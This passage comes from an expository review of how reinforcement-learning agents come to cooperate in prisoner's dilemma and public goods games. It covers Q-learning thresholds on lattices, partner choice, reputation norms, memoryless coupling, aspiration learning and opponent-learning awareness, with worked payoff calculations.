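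This is the condition for grim trigger to be stable in a two-player donation game. Contributing costs a player 1 − g, and a partner's contribution is worth g to it. With this cost and benefit, grim trigger is stable when γ exceeds (1 − g)/g, which is the same inequality rearranged. So cooperation in the five-player game begins at about the values of γ and g where two of the players could sustain it on their own.

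The derivation also shows why observation matters. Suppose a player free-rides when it is its turn to contribute. Its partner contributed in the previous round and is due to free-ride in this one, so nobody contributes. A partner that sees this can stop contributing, which leaves both players with 0 from then on. A partner that recorded only its own actions would keep contributing every second round whatever the player did, so the player could collect g in those rounds without ever contributing.

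Exploration raises the threshold a little, because a random move can break the exchange. Li and colleagues' formula includes a term for this and gives about 0.531, while the simulations they compare it with give 0.533. A simple allowance for exploration produces nearly the same figure. If the partner's contribution counts only when neither player explores in that round, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + γ(1 − ε)²), which is 0.531 at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. (Two payoff labels in the preprint's derivation appear to be swapped, but its final formula is consistent with the reasoning here.)

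The threshold depends heavily on patience. At γ = 0.5, it would rise to 0.667, and a player who ignored the future would contribute only above 1, where there is no dilemma. Li and colleagues conclude that far-sighted players who seldom explore are the most likely to return a neighbour's contribution.

Cooperation could survive at much lower synergy factors if all four neighbours contributed in return for a player's contribution. The player would then earn 4g in the second round, and the threshold would fall to 1/(1 + 4γ), or 0.217. But this requires four neighbours who already reciprocate. Learners who start from general free-riding are more likely to find one such neighbour than four, which would explain why the calculation for a pair predicts the simulations so well.

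### The chessboard pattern

Li and colleagues found that contributors and free-riders tend to form a checkerboard pattern, in which each player does the opposite of its four neighbours. This pattern is unsurprising in the snowdrift game, where players do best by doing the opposite of their co-players, but in the public goods game only repeated play can explain it.

The pattern helps produce the first jump and works against the second, probably because of the payoffs. Suppose players on the two colours of the board take turns contributing. At a synergy factor of 0.55, a player loses 0.45 in the round when it contributes alone, then earns 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 in the next, when all four neighbours contribute. Two neighbours taking turns would barely break even, so each extra neighbour who joins the pattern makes contributing more worthwhile.

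The same arrangement becomes an obstacle when full cooperation is possible. At a synergy factor of 0.8, players on the alternating board earn −0.2 and 3.2 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5 per round. If everyone contributed in every round, each would earn 3 per round. A single player who contributes when it is their turn to free-ride earns 3 instead of 3.2 in that round. They have no immediate reason to change unless their neighbours change too, so the population can stay in a pattern that gives everyone half of what they would earn under full cooperation.

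Li and colleagues' theory covers only the first jump. The position of the second, near 0.803, comes from simulation, and the chessboard argument does not predict it.

### A coarser view of the neighbours

Three months earlier, Zheng and colleagues had published a public goods model with the same five-player groups on a lattice but a much simpler state. Their learners only compare the numbers of contributors and free-riders among their neighbours and do not record their own last action, so the Q-table has three states and six entries. As in Li and colleagues' model, a player learns only from the game it starts.

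Zheng and colleagues simulated 10,000 players with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.01. They report thresholds for the multiplication factor r. Dividing these thresholds by five makes them comparable with Li and colleagues' synergy factors.

| Study | How players learn | What the state holds | Synergy factor at which cooperation appears |
|---|---|---|---|
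| Li and colleagues | Imitation | No state | 0.96 |
| Li and colleagues | Q-learning | Own last action and the number of other contributors | 0.534 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Imitation | No state | 0.918 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Q-learning | Whether contributors or free-riders are more numerous | 0.658 |

The imitation threshold in Zheng and colleagues' model rises to 0.96 if all players update simultaneously, matching Li and colleagues' figure. The two studies' baselines are therefore comparable, and Q-learners in both begin to cooperate well below the imitation thresholds.

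Most of the cooperation in Zheng and colleagues' model comes from players who see more free-riders than contributors. These players cannot tell whether all their neighbours free-ride or one contributes. At r = 3.32, a player whose neighbours all free-ride loses 0.336 by contributing. If one neighbour contributes, the player earns 0.328 by contributing and 0.664 by free-riding. Free-riding earns more, but it also pushes the group back towards nobody contributing and everyone earning 0. Players who value the future learn to contribute some of the time to avoid this.

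This is a weaker form of cooperation than a settled strategy such as win-stay, lose-shift. Zheng and colleagues followed the Q-table of a typical player just above the threshold. Free-riding usually had the higher value, and contributing overtook it only occasionally, though more often at higher r. The Q-learning contributors also don't protect one another. They are scattered evenly over the lattice, whereas contributors under imitation survive by forming clusters, in which they benefit from each other's contributions.

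The coarse state may explain why cooperation needs a higher synergy factor in Zheng and colleagues' model than in Li and colleagues'. To take turns contributing, each of two neighbours must free-ride after contributing alone and contribute after the other has contributed alone. If everyone else free-rides, a learner in Zheng and colleagues' model sees more free-riders than contributors in both cases. It has a single row for both and no record of its own last action, so it cannot alternate. But Li and colleagues' state adds both an exact count and the player's own action, and the two studies do not show how much of the difference is due to each.

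Zheng and colleagues also let players opt out of the game for a fixed income of 1. Cooperation then appears at r = 2.02, the lowest threshold in their study, but this is weak evidence about the effect of observing co-players. Only participants share the pool, so opting out shrinks the groups. A player whose neighbours have all opted out gets its whole multiplied contribution back and earns r − 1, which is more than the fixed income when r exceeds 2. With one other participant, a player also earns more by contributing than by free-riding when r exceeds 2. The threshold is therefore almost exactly the value of r at which the dilemma disappears in the smallest groups.

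More surprisingly, cooperation falls as r rises from 2.13 to 2.50. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to players who waver between free-riding and opting out, which makes their neighbours' situation harder to predict. In this range, a moderate discount factor produces the most cooperation, whereas at r = 2.05 and r = 2.66, cooperation always increases with the discount factor.

### What a comparison with imitation leaves open

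The gap between 0.96 and 0.534 can't be attributed to observing others alone, because Q-learners, unlike imitators, also take future rewards into account, explore at random and keep a record of their experience. Any of these differences could lower the threshold. To isolate the effect of observation, Li and colleagues would have needed a third curve, for self-regarding Q-learners on the same lattice.

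The turn-taking argument predicts that these learners would free-ride whenever the synergy factor is below 1, because no neighbour's next move would depend on what they did. That prediction needs support from a simulation, because short-sighted learners in the two-player game sometimes cooperated when similar reasoning predicted they would not.

Earlier work gives the prediction some support. According to Fan and colleagues, most studies found that Q-learning failed to produce cooperation in well-mixed populations or on networks where all players have the same number of neighbours. But their own study concerns the prisoner's dilemma.

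Zheng and colleagues find in their 2026 review that most reinforcement learning studies of the public goods game do use self-regarding states. However, these studies often add another mechanism. For example, *Synergistic effects of adaptive reward and reinforcement learning* (2023) combines self-regarding Q-learning with rewards that adapt during the game. High cooperation in such a model could not serve as the missing baseline, because the added rewards might have caused it.

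Reinforcement learning is also not always better for cooperation than its alternatives. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed different strategy-update rules in populations that play in groups. Players who learned autonomously reduced cooperation when the dilemma was weak and increased it when the dilemma was strong. Li and colleagues' first jump occurs where contributing greatly reduces a player's own payoff, so a comparison with imitation there is likely to favour reinforcement learning.

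The evidence from public goods games is suggestive. Li and colleagues' derivation explains why learners who see their neighbours' contributions should begin to cooperate near 1/(1 + γ), and the simulations agree closely. But the evidence does not show that otherwise identical learners fail to cooperate when they cannot see those contributions.

### Choosing partners by their last action

Partner choice lets learners punish more precisely than withholding a contribution from a whole group does, because they can avoid a defector without harming anyone else. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) tested whether Q-learners discover this for themselves.

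In every round, each agent sees the last action of every other agent and picks one of them to play the prisoner's dilemma with once. The chosen agent cannot refuse. The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which correspond to b = 0.5 in the one-parameter game. Each agent has two small neural networks, one for choosing a partner and one for choosing whether to cooperate. It receives no reward for its choice of partner, so it must learn which partners are good choices from the game that follows.

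When playing, an agent sees only its partner's last action, which is enough to learn tit-for-tat. It uses a discount factor of 0.99 and explores in 10% of its partner choices and 5% of its game moves.

The populations went through the same sequence of changes, averaged over 14 runs.

| Training episodes | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Before about 2,500 | Agents choose partners poorly, and almost all learn to defect |
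| From about 2,500 | Agents learn to pick cooperators, mostly in order to exploit them |
| From about 5,000 | Exploitation falls steeply as agents learn to retaliate |
| From about 7,500 | Mutual cooperation rises steadily as tit-for-tat spreads |
| At about 10,000 | Mutual cooperation becomes the most common outcome, and 90% of chosen partners cooperated in their last game |
| After about 15,000 | A large majority of games end in mutual cooperation |

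Exploitation comes before cooperation because the agents learn to choose partners before they have any reason to cooperate. Once they can recognise cooperators, defecting against them earns a high reward. But cooperators also play more often, because all the agents prefer to choose them as partners. Some of their games are with other cooperators, and through exploration more agents can discover that cooperating attracts partners.

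When Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi paired agents at random, the agents soon learned to defect and never cooperated. This control is more informative than a comparison with imitation because the populations with and without partner choice both consist of Q-learners with the same payoffs, so it shows that partner choice made the difference. It is also evidence against the idea that seeing a co-player's last action is enough to produce cooperation. Two agents trained as a fixed pair also learned to defect every time.

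The payoffs may help cooperators in a way that other versions of the game would not. An exploited player earns 0, the same as a player whom nobody picks, so cooperators lose nothing when defectors pick them. In the one-parameter game, a cooperator would lose b in each such encounter. These losses would accumulate during the long phase of exploitation and might make it harder for cooperation to get started.

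Tit-for-tat has a weakness here too. When an agent defects against a defector, the others see that its last action was "defect" but cannot see that it was retaliating, so they are less likely to pick it. Agents that always cooperate avoid this problem and still benefit from the retaliation of others, and they earned the most in the third phase. Yet most agents adopted tit-for-tat, and without them defectors would have gone unpunished.

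With a higher exploration rate, the population moved through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative. When the rate was too low, the population did not reach the cooperative phase even in twice as many episodes.

### Reputations and social norms

A reputation can show whether a defection was justified, which a player's last action alone cannot. It also lets players respond to co-players they have never met. Researchers call it indirect reciprocity when players help others based on how those others have treated third parties.

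A social norm is a rule that assigns a player a new reputation based on an observed action. The simplest norms label a player good or bad based on what it did and the reputation of the player it acted toward. The table gives the new reputation under four norms that *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) describes.

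| Norm | Cooperates with good | Cooperates with bad | Defects against good | Defects against bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring is equivalent to showing everyone's last action, so it has the same weakness as the partner choice model, where whoever punishes a defector looks like a defector. Stern judging gives a good reputation to players who punish defectors and a bad one to players who help them. In evolutionary models, this norm supports cooperation well because a population that cooperates only with players with good reputations can resist any other strategy.

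*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Q-learners can use reputations. Ten agents met at random and played a donation game with a cost of 1. A central authority assigned reputations by stern judging, with an error rate of one in a thousand. The agents learned for 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each.

The Q-learners mostly failed to cooperate. With a benefit of 5, evolutionary models predict about 70% cooperation, but the Q-learners cooperated barely more than they did under a norm that gave everyone a bad reputation. With a benefit of 10, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

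Anastassacos, García and colleagues attribute this failure to a coordination problem. Stern judging makes cooperation stable once players use the labels, but universal defection remains stable too. At first, the agents act erratically, so a reputation is a poor predictor of how its owner will behave. Once agents learn to ignore reputations, they have no reason to care about their own. Even agents that do use the labels may disagree about what they mean, since cooperating only with players labelled "bad" can work as well as the opposite rule if everybody follows it.

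In a further experiment, fixed agents that cooperated only with good players replaced some of the learners. With a benefit of 5, these agents had to make up a fifth of the population before the remaining learners reliably learned to cooperate. The fixed agents reduced the gains from defecting and established which label meant "trustworthy".

A second remedy changed each agent's reward to a mixture of its actual payoff and the payoff its strategy would earn against itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because it made agents more willing to cooperate but did not settle what the labels meant. When combined with only 5% fixed agents, it raised cooperation to at least 90%. But an agent with this reward no longer learns from its own payoff alone, so the result goes beyond what observation can achieve.

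The task became harder when the agents also had to assign reputations. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent judged both players and received no reward for doing so. Without help, the learners defected. Replacing half the population with fixed agents produced only 30% cooperation among the rest, and adding the changed reward raised this to 80%. In about three quarters of cases, the agents then settled on image scoring rather than stern judging.

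Smit and Santos report that agents learned to cooperate at a high level under a fixed norm, stern judging. The benefit of cooperation was 10 times its cost, the same ratio at which the earlier learners had reached only 40% cooperation. The population had a majority of 45 agents and a minority of 5. Agents could treat members of the two groups differently, but both groups earned similar payoffs. The results come from 50 runs of 250,000 interactions each.

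The way agents assign credit may account for much of the difference. When an agent in Smit and Santos's model receives help, it credits the benefit to the last action it took towards a player of the same kind as its helper. If that action was to cooperate, the value of cooperating rises immediately. The agents in the earlier study had to learn this connection through the value of later rounds. But the two studies also differ in population size, learning rate and the frequency of random actions, and neither tests these differences separately.

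The norm also affected who benefited. When Smit and Santos applied stern judging within groups and image scoring between them, some populations learned to cooperate fairly, but in many others only the majority received the benefits of cooperation. A reputation system can therefore produce a good deal of cooperation while excluding a minority from its benefits.

All these systems depend on players being identifiable. *Modeling Human Reputation-seeking Behavior In A Spatio-temporally Complex Public Good Provision Game* compares identifiable and anonymous players in a more complex public goods game called Clean Up. Both groups of people and learning agents that use a model of reputation-based cooperation succeed only when players can identify each other.

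### Reputation outside the state

Some models use reputation but give the learner no information about its co-players. In *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (Xie and Szolnoki, 2025), the amount that cooperators invest depends partly on the reputation of the player who organises the group, so reputation changes the game as well as what anyone might learn about the others.

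*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a self-regarding state. Its 40,000 players occupy a lattice, and each plays the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Cooperating raises a player's reputation, and the player's reward is a weighted sum of its payoff and reputation. Players whose reputation is lower than their neighbours' explore more, which gives them more chances to recover it.

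When reputation has a moderate weight in the reward, cooperators with high reputations and defectors with low ones form a stable chessboard pattern. With a larger weight, almost everyone cooperates. These players have a direct incentive to cooperate that Li and colleagues' public goods players lack, so the two models are not competing explanations. But the result means that a chessboard pattern on a lattice is not by itself evidence that players are responding to their neighbours' past actions.

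## The case that an agent's own payoffs are enough

Some learners cooperate for long stretches without recording anyone's actions, which is the best evidence for the view that an agent needs only its own payoffs. On this view, a payoff already reflects the co-player's behaviour, so a learner that responds to its payoffs also responds to its co-player. An agent can also count on seeing its own payoffs, whereas a co-player's actions may be hidden.

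### How memoryless learners become coupled

A memoryless Q-learner keeps one value estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. Only immediate payoffs can make the two differ, and these favour defection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found that two such learners often cooperate anyway. They attribute this to "spontaneous coupling", in which the two independent learners' estimates begin to rise and fall together.

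In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each have $2 and can invest it in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally between the players whether or not they invested. At g = 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor ends up with $1.80 and the other player with $3.80. A player always gains $0.20 by defecting, and each gets $1.60 more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, so the game is equivalent to the one-parameter game at b = 0.125.

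Banchio and Mantegazza simulated learners with an exploration rate of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9. The learners settled on defection only when g was low. At higher values they cooperated most of the time, with brief and irregular spells of defection. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Both players cooperate. Now and then one of them defects while exploring and earns 3.8 instead of 3.6, so the value of defecting slowly rises.
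2. For one player, say Alice, the value of defecting overtakes the value of cooperating, and she starts to defect. Bob now earns only 1.8 by cooperating. His value of cooperating soon falls below his value of defecting, so he defects too.
3. Mutual defection pays 2, so the value of defecting falls for both. They now cooperate only when they explore, so the value of cooperating hardly changes and stays close to what mutual cooperation used to earn.
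4. The value of defecting drops below the value of cooperating for both players at about the same time, and they go back to cooperating.

The players spend much more time cooperating than defecting because of the sizes of the updates. Suppose both of a player's entries are 36, the value of permanent mutual cooperation at γ = 0.9.

| What the player does | Entry it updates | New estimate | Change in the entry |
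|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator | Defect | 3.8 + 0.9 × 36 = 36.2 | +0.01 |
| Cooperates with a defector | Cooperate | 1.8 + 0.9 × 36 = 34.2 | −0.09 |
| Defects on a defector | Defect | 2 + 0.9 × 36 = 34.4 | −0.08 |

One round of mutual defection cancels out eight profitable experiments with defection. A cooperating player tries defection about once every 20 rounds, so eight experiments take about 160 rounds. Alice also rarely finds out how little she would earn by cooperating with a defector, because Bob tends to go back to cooperating at the same time as she does.

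Banchio and Mantegazza studied when this happens by replacing the random updates with their averages and assuming that both players start with the same estimates. Cooperation can then persist only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), or 1 − √(b/(1 + b)) in the one-parameter game. The limit is 67% at g = 1.8 and 59% at b = 0.2, far above the 10% or less that researchers usually choose. Players who explore more than this try both actions often enough to learn that defection yields a higher payoff.

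Below the limit, the outcome depends on the initial estimates, some of which lead to permanent defection. If the players reach the cooperative cycle, the formula implies that they prefer cooperation about 99% of the time at g = 1.8 and an exploration rate of 0.1. When the players start with different estimates, the averaged system becomes chaotic, but the formula fits the simulations reasonably well.

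The underlying cause is that the learner's two entries change at different speeds. A cooperating learner updates its entry for cooperation in almost every round, but its entry for defection only when it explores. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners who update every entry at the same speed learn to defect. A learner can do this by working out what payoff the other action would have given and updating both entries after each round. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, it needs only its own payoff and the payoff table, from which it can infer the co-player's action. Coupled learners therefore cooperate partly because they make poor use of the information they have.

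### Exploration and how long coupling lasts

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, analyse the random updates directly and reach a less favourable conclusion. Two memoryless learners that don't explore can keep cooperating forever, because neither tries anything else. But if they keep exploring at a small constant rate, only mutual defection is stable in the long run.

Players can leave cooperation more easily than defection. A series of separate exploratory moves can take the pair from cooperation to defection. Once both players have learned how badly cooperation does against a defector, they can leave defection only if both explore in the same round. If each explores with probability ε, the chance of this is proportional to ε², so it is very rare when ε is small.

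Learners can still take a very long time to reach defection. Xu and Zhao simulated the same investment game for up to ten billion rounds when learning and exploration were slowest. Lowering the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation when g was 1.6 or less, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza's formula predicts an increase. With a learning rate of 0.005, the learners eventually settled on mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where defecting on a cooperator earns only 7% more than cooperating.

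Xu and Zhao attribute the disagreement to the averaging. If two players start with the same estimates and receive average updates, their estimates stay identical. Actual updates differ between the players, and these differences can build up until both players start defecting.

The discount factor γ also matters, even though a memoryless learner cannot connect its current action to its co-player's later response. Every update adds γ times the learner's highest entry, even when the action just tried paid badly. A high discount factor therefore keeps a poor action's entry close to the best action's, and the learner takes longer to tell them apart. In Xu and Zhao's price competition game, the time to reach the competitive outcome grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor.

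Cooperation also depends on how the learners choose which actions to explore. The epsilon-greedy rule explores every action equally often, regardless of its estimated value. Under Boltzmann exploration, learners try an action less often the further its estimated value falls below that of the best action. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derives a formula that uses the learning rate and the payoffs to determine whether memoryless learners will cooperate or defect as exploration approaches zero. Xu and Zhao note that in his analysis mutual cooperation can be stable under Boltzmann exploration, because players who rate defection very poorly almost never try it again.

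*The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game* (Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues, 2017) also gives a condition on the payoffs and learning parameters that helps memoryless learners cooperate. *Learned Collusion* (2023), however, argues that memoryless learners cannot sustain high prices once exploration fades, and that sellers must then respond to each other's prices.

### Why a memoryless learner is exploitable

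A memoryless learner cannot punish a defection, which is Bertrand and colleagues' main objection to this kind of cooperation. Suppose Bob's values for both moves are near 36, with cooperating 0.5 ahead of defecting. Each time Alice defects on him, his value of cooperating falls by about 0.09, so she can defect six times before he changes his move. A win-stay, lose-shift player would respond in the next round.

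A co-player that always defects can exploit Bob for much longer. If both of his entries start at 36, he will cooperate with such a player about 360 times in the first 900 rounds, ignoring exploration. Whenever he defects, he earns only 2 and his value for defecting falls, so cooperating soon looks better again. Both entries fall together, and he keeps switching between the two actions until the entry for cooperating is clearly lower.

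This lowers Bob's payoff, but always defecting isn't a good strategy for Alice either. She averages about 2.7 per round over those 900 rounds, compared with 3.6 from mutual cooperation. Memory doesn't fully protect a player against a fixed defector, since a player who kept to win-stay, lose-shift would still cooperate every second round. But win-stay, lose-shift responds to each defection at once, while a memoryless learner often ignores an occasional defection.

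Defenders of coupling can reply that a co-player who is also learning changes its behaviour, unlike a fixed defector. When Alice starts to defect, Bob soon does the same. The value she assigns to defecting then falls, and her own learning rule returns her to cooperation without anyone having to deter her.

This reply gives more weight to how much of the time learners cooperate than to which strategy they finally settle on. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, use the same measure for learners that observe both players' actions. They expect pricing algorithms in real markets to keep exploring in order to adapt to changes, in which case the algorithms may never settle on one strategy.

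The reply depends on both players continuing to learn in much the same way. In Xu and Zhao's price competition game, the players reached the competitive outcome fairly quickly if one of them stopped exploring or tried only immediately profitable actions. Coupling therefore gives little protection against a co-player that learns differently.

*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) provides evidence for both sides. The study examined two memoryless learners with Boltzmann exploration and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under some conditions, the learners cooperated for so long that their cooperation would look stable to an observer. Goll and colleagues used their model to show that this phase is metastable (long-lasting but not an equilibrium) and that other players can exploit it.

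Earlier mathematical models misdescribed these learners because they in effect assumed that a learner updates both entries at once. This fits Banchio and Mantegazza's explanation that coupling depends on uneven updating. Goll and colleagues also found that a higher discount factor can make the learners oscillate without ever settling on a pair of strategies.

### Aspiration learning

A learner whose next move depends on its last payoff can punish a co-player it cannot see. An aspiration learner does this by repeating an action that yielded a higher payoff than it expected and changing one that yielded a lower payoff. The expected payoff is called its aspiration level.

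The Bush–Mosteller rule is the classic version. The player keeps no estimates of long-run value, only a probability of cooperating, which it adjusts after every round. Tanabe and Masuda (2011), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, first calculate how satisfied the player is:

satisfaction = tanh[β × (payoff − aspiration)]

The function tanh turns any difference into a number between −1 and 1, and β sets how sensitive the player is to it. A satisfaction of 0.3 moves the probability of the action just taken 30% of the way towards 1, and a satisfaction of −0.3 moves it 30% of the way towards 0. The aspiration level then moves a fraction h of the way towards the latest payoff.

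Tanabe and Masuda use T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, with β = 3. Suppose h is 0.1 and Alice has an aspiration of 2.2 and a 0.1 probability of cooperating. She and Bob both defect, so she gets 2. Her satisfaction is tanh(3 × −0.2), or about −0.54. Her probability of defecting falls by 54%, from 0.9 to 0.42, so her probability of cooperating next time is 0.58. Her aspiration drops to 2.18. If Bob had cooperated, she would have earned 5 and been almost certain to defect again.

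If the aspiration level is fixed and the player is very sensitive, its behaviour depends only on which payoffs satisfy it. A player with an aspiration between P and R is satisfied only by T and R, so it plays win-stay, lose-shift. A player with a lower aspiration is also satisfied by mutual defection, while one with a higher aspiration is not satisfied even by mutual cooperation. Tanabe and Masuda find that two players with fixed aspirations sustain mutual cooperation only if both aspirations lie between P and R.

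Adjustable aspirations can bring players into this range. Two players who start with low aspirations are satisfied with mutual defection, and their aspirations rise towards 2 without passing it. A single mistake can then start cooperation. The table follows Alice and Bob from a round in which Alice cooperates by accident, assuming that they always switch actions after a disappointing payoff.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Aspirations afterwards (Alice, Bob) |
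|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates by mistake, gets 0 | Defects, gets 5 | 1.80, 2.30 |
| 2 | Defects, gets 2 | Defects, gets 2 | 1.82, 2.27 |
| 3 | Defects, gets 5 | Cooperates, gets 0 | 2.14, 2.04 |
| 4 | Defects, gets 2 | Defects, gets 2 | 2.12, 2.04 |
| 5 | Cooperates, gets 4 | Cooperates, gets 4 | 2.31, 2.23 |

Bob's lucky payoff in round 1 makes him dissatisfied with mutual defection, so he tries cooperating in round 3. Alice exploits him, which raises her aspiration above 2 as well. Both are now dissatisfied with mutual defection, and they switch to cooperation together. Their aspirations then climb towards 4.

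This works only if aspirations change slowly. Bob's aspiration must still be above 2 after Alice exploits him in round 3, which requires (P − S)/(T − P) to be less than (1 − h)². With these payoffs, h must be below about 0.18.

Tanabe and Masuda also let the starting aspiration and the speed h evolve in a population of 500 players. Over a wide range of conditions, populations that began by defecting evolved to cooperate only if players could adjust their aspirations. Their model builds on Karandikar and colleagues (1998), who showed that two players with slowly changing aspirations can end up cooperating most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza recognise a similar pattern in those aspiration models, although their own learners have no explicit aspiration level.

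A player that uses aspiration learning does not need to see its co-player's actions. But in the two-player game its payoffs reveal those actions, so aspiration learning does not show that a player can do without the information.

### Judging a partner by actions or by results

In more complex games, cooperation and defection are sequences of moves, and it may be unclear what a single move will lead to. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, researchers at Facebook, built one agent for such games that judges its partner's actions and another that considers only its own rewards.

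*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes the agent that judges actions. During training, it learns to play cooperatively by maximising the two players' combined reward, and selfishly by maximising its own. It starts by cooperating with each new partner. After each move, it estimates how much more the partner gained than it would have from the cooperative move, and adds this to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly until the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

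In the one-parameter prisoner's dilemma at b = 0.2, a single round of punishment is enough to deter defection, as it is for win-stay, lose-shift. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, if a partner would lose enough when cooperation ends, it does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating, even if it knows everything about the agent.

The agent was tested in a grid game called Coins and in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 and the other loses 2, so both do best if neither tries to score. The agent maintained cooperation in both games. Judging a move by how much it benefited the partner was important because several ways of playing can be equally cooperative, and an agent that expected one exact move would punish harmless differences.

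These results also support the case for observation. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent cannot maintain cooperation in either game if it sees only the current screen and has no memory of its partner's earlier behavior.

The agent in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) remembers only its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly while it is below. The threshold lies between what the agent would earn from mutual cooperation and what it would earn by cooperating with a defector. At b = 0.2, these payoffs are 1 and −0.2, so a threshold one tenth of the way from 1 to −0.2 would be 0.88.

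Against a permanent defector, the agent's average payoff falls below 0.88 and stays there, because mutual defection gives it 0 per round. A partner can restore cooperation by cooperating while the agent is still defecting. The agent then earns 1.2 per round, which raises its average until it cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer compare this to "giving flowers to apologize".

They prove that, in the long run, this agent earns the full cooperative reward with a cooperative partner, and that a partner who keeps the agent's reward below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof requires that average rewards eventually stop depending on how the game started. In shorter games, the agent simulates many games against cooperators and defectors to set a threshold that allows for some bad luck.

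Peysakhovich and Lerer designed a game called Fishery in which the agent cannot see its partner. Two players fish on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 each, but any that a player leaves alone swim to the other side and mature, where they are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other player. In games against trained partners, the agent kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly limited its losses against defectors. Two such agents also did well together.

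However, the agent learns to cooperate through training in which each player also receives the other's reward, and it needs simulated games to set its threshold. The results show that once it has learned to cooperate, its own rewards can be enough for it to decide when to punish.

Judging a co-player only by one's own rewards fails when harm is rare but large. In standard Pong, an agent using this method did well, and the method is simpler than judging actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the game so that a player who concedes a point loses 2/p with probability p, and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2, but if p is 0.1, a player who concedes ten points has a 35% chance of losing nothing. In short games of this kind, defectors exploited the agent before it could detect the defection from its rewards.

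The agent that judges actions avoided this exploitation because it responds to the expected harm of scoring, which is the same in both versions. But it has to see what its partner does, which it could not do in Fishery.

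## The case that agents must infer and influence how co-players learn

Lerer and Peysakhovich decided in advance how their agents would punish a defector. An agent that must learn when to punish has a harder task, because its co-player's strategy changes as both of them learn. Some researchers conclude that, to produce cooperation, an agent must do more than react to past actions and must use the history of play to work out what kind of player it faces and how its own behaviour will change that player.

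The main evidence for this view is that independent learners often settle on defection even when they can see everything that happened in the last round. In the experiments reported in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each player has a memory-one strategy, which consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and a fifth for the first round. A "naive learner" repeatedly adjusts these probabilities in whichever direction most increases its own discounted payoff, as if its co-player's strategy were fixed.

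The payoffs T, R, P and S were 0, −1, −2 and −3. Adding 2 to each gives the one-parameter game at b = 1, where mutual cooperation earns 1 per round and mutual defection earns 0. On that scale, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 over 50 runs. They learned to defect even though they observed both players' last actions, had a discount factor of 0.96 and could calculate exactly how each adjustment would affect their payoffs.

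This is a harder game than the ones in which Q-learners cooperated. At b = 1, grim trigger can still sustain cooperation, but the win-stay, lose-shift strategy that Ding and colleagues' learners found at b = 0.2 is not an equilibrium at any discount factor. Much of the work on influencing co-players uses payoffs equivalent to b = 1. The failure of naive learners at b = 1 does not mean that learners who only observe each other will fail in milder dilemmas.

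### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster and colleagues proposed a rule called learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent evaluates a strategy by how well it will do after the co-player has taken one learning step in response, rather than by how well it does against the co-player's current strategy.

Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected discounted payoffs. A naive co-player changes θ₂ by η∇₂V₂, where ∇₂ is the rate of change with respect to θ₂ and η is the size of its step. The LOLA agent, whose own step size is δ, changes its strategy by

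δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the naive learner's update. The second multiplies how much a change in the co-player's strategy would benefit the agent by how much the agent's own strategy alters the direction in which the co-player learns.

A two-round example shows the difference. Bob can help Alice by giving up 0.2 of his own payoff to raise hers by 1.2. If he does, Alice can do the same for him in the next round, where payoffs are multiplied by 0.9. Bob helps with probability q and Alice reciprocates with probability r, both currently 0.5. Alice's expected payoff is q(1.2 − 0.18r), and Bob's is q(1.08r − 0.2).

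If Alice is naive, she notices only that reciprocating lowers her payoff, by 0.09 per unit of r, so she learns to reciprocate less. Once r falls below about 0.19, Bob learns to stop helping.

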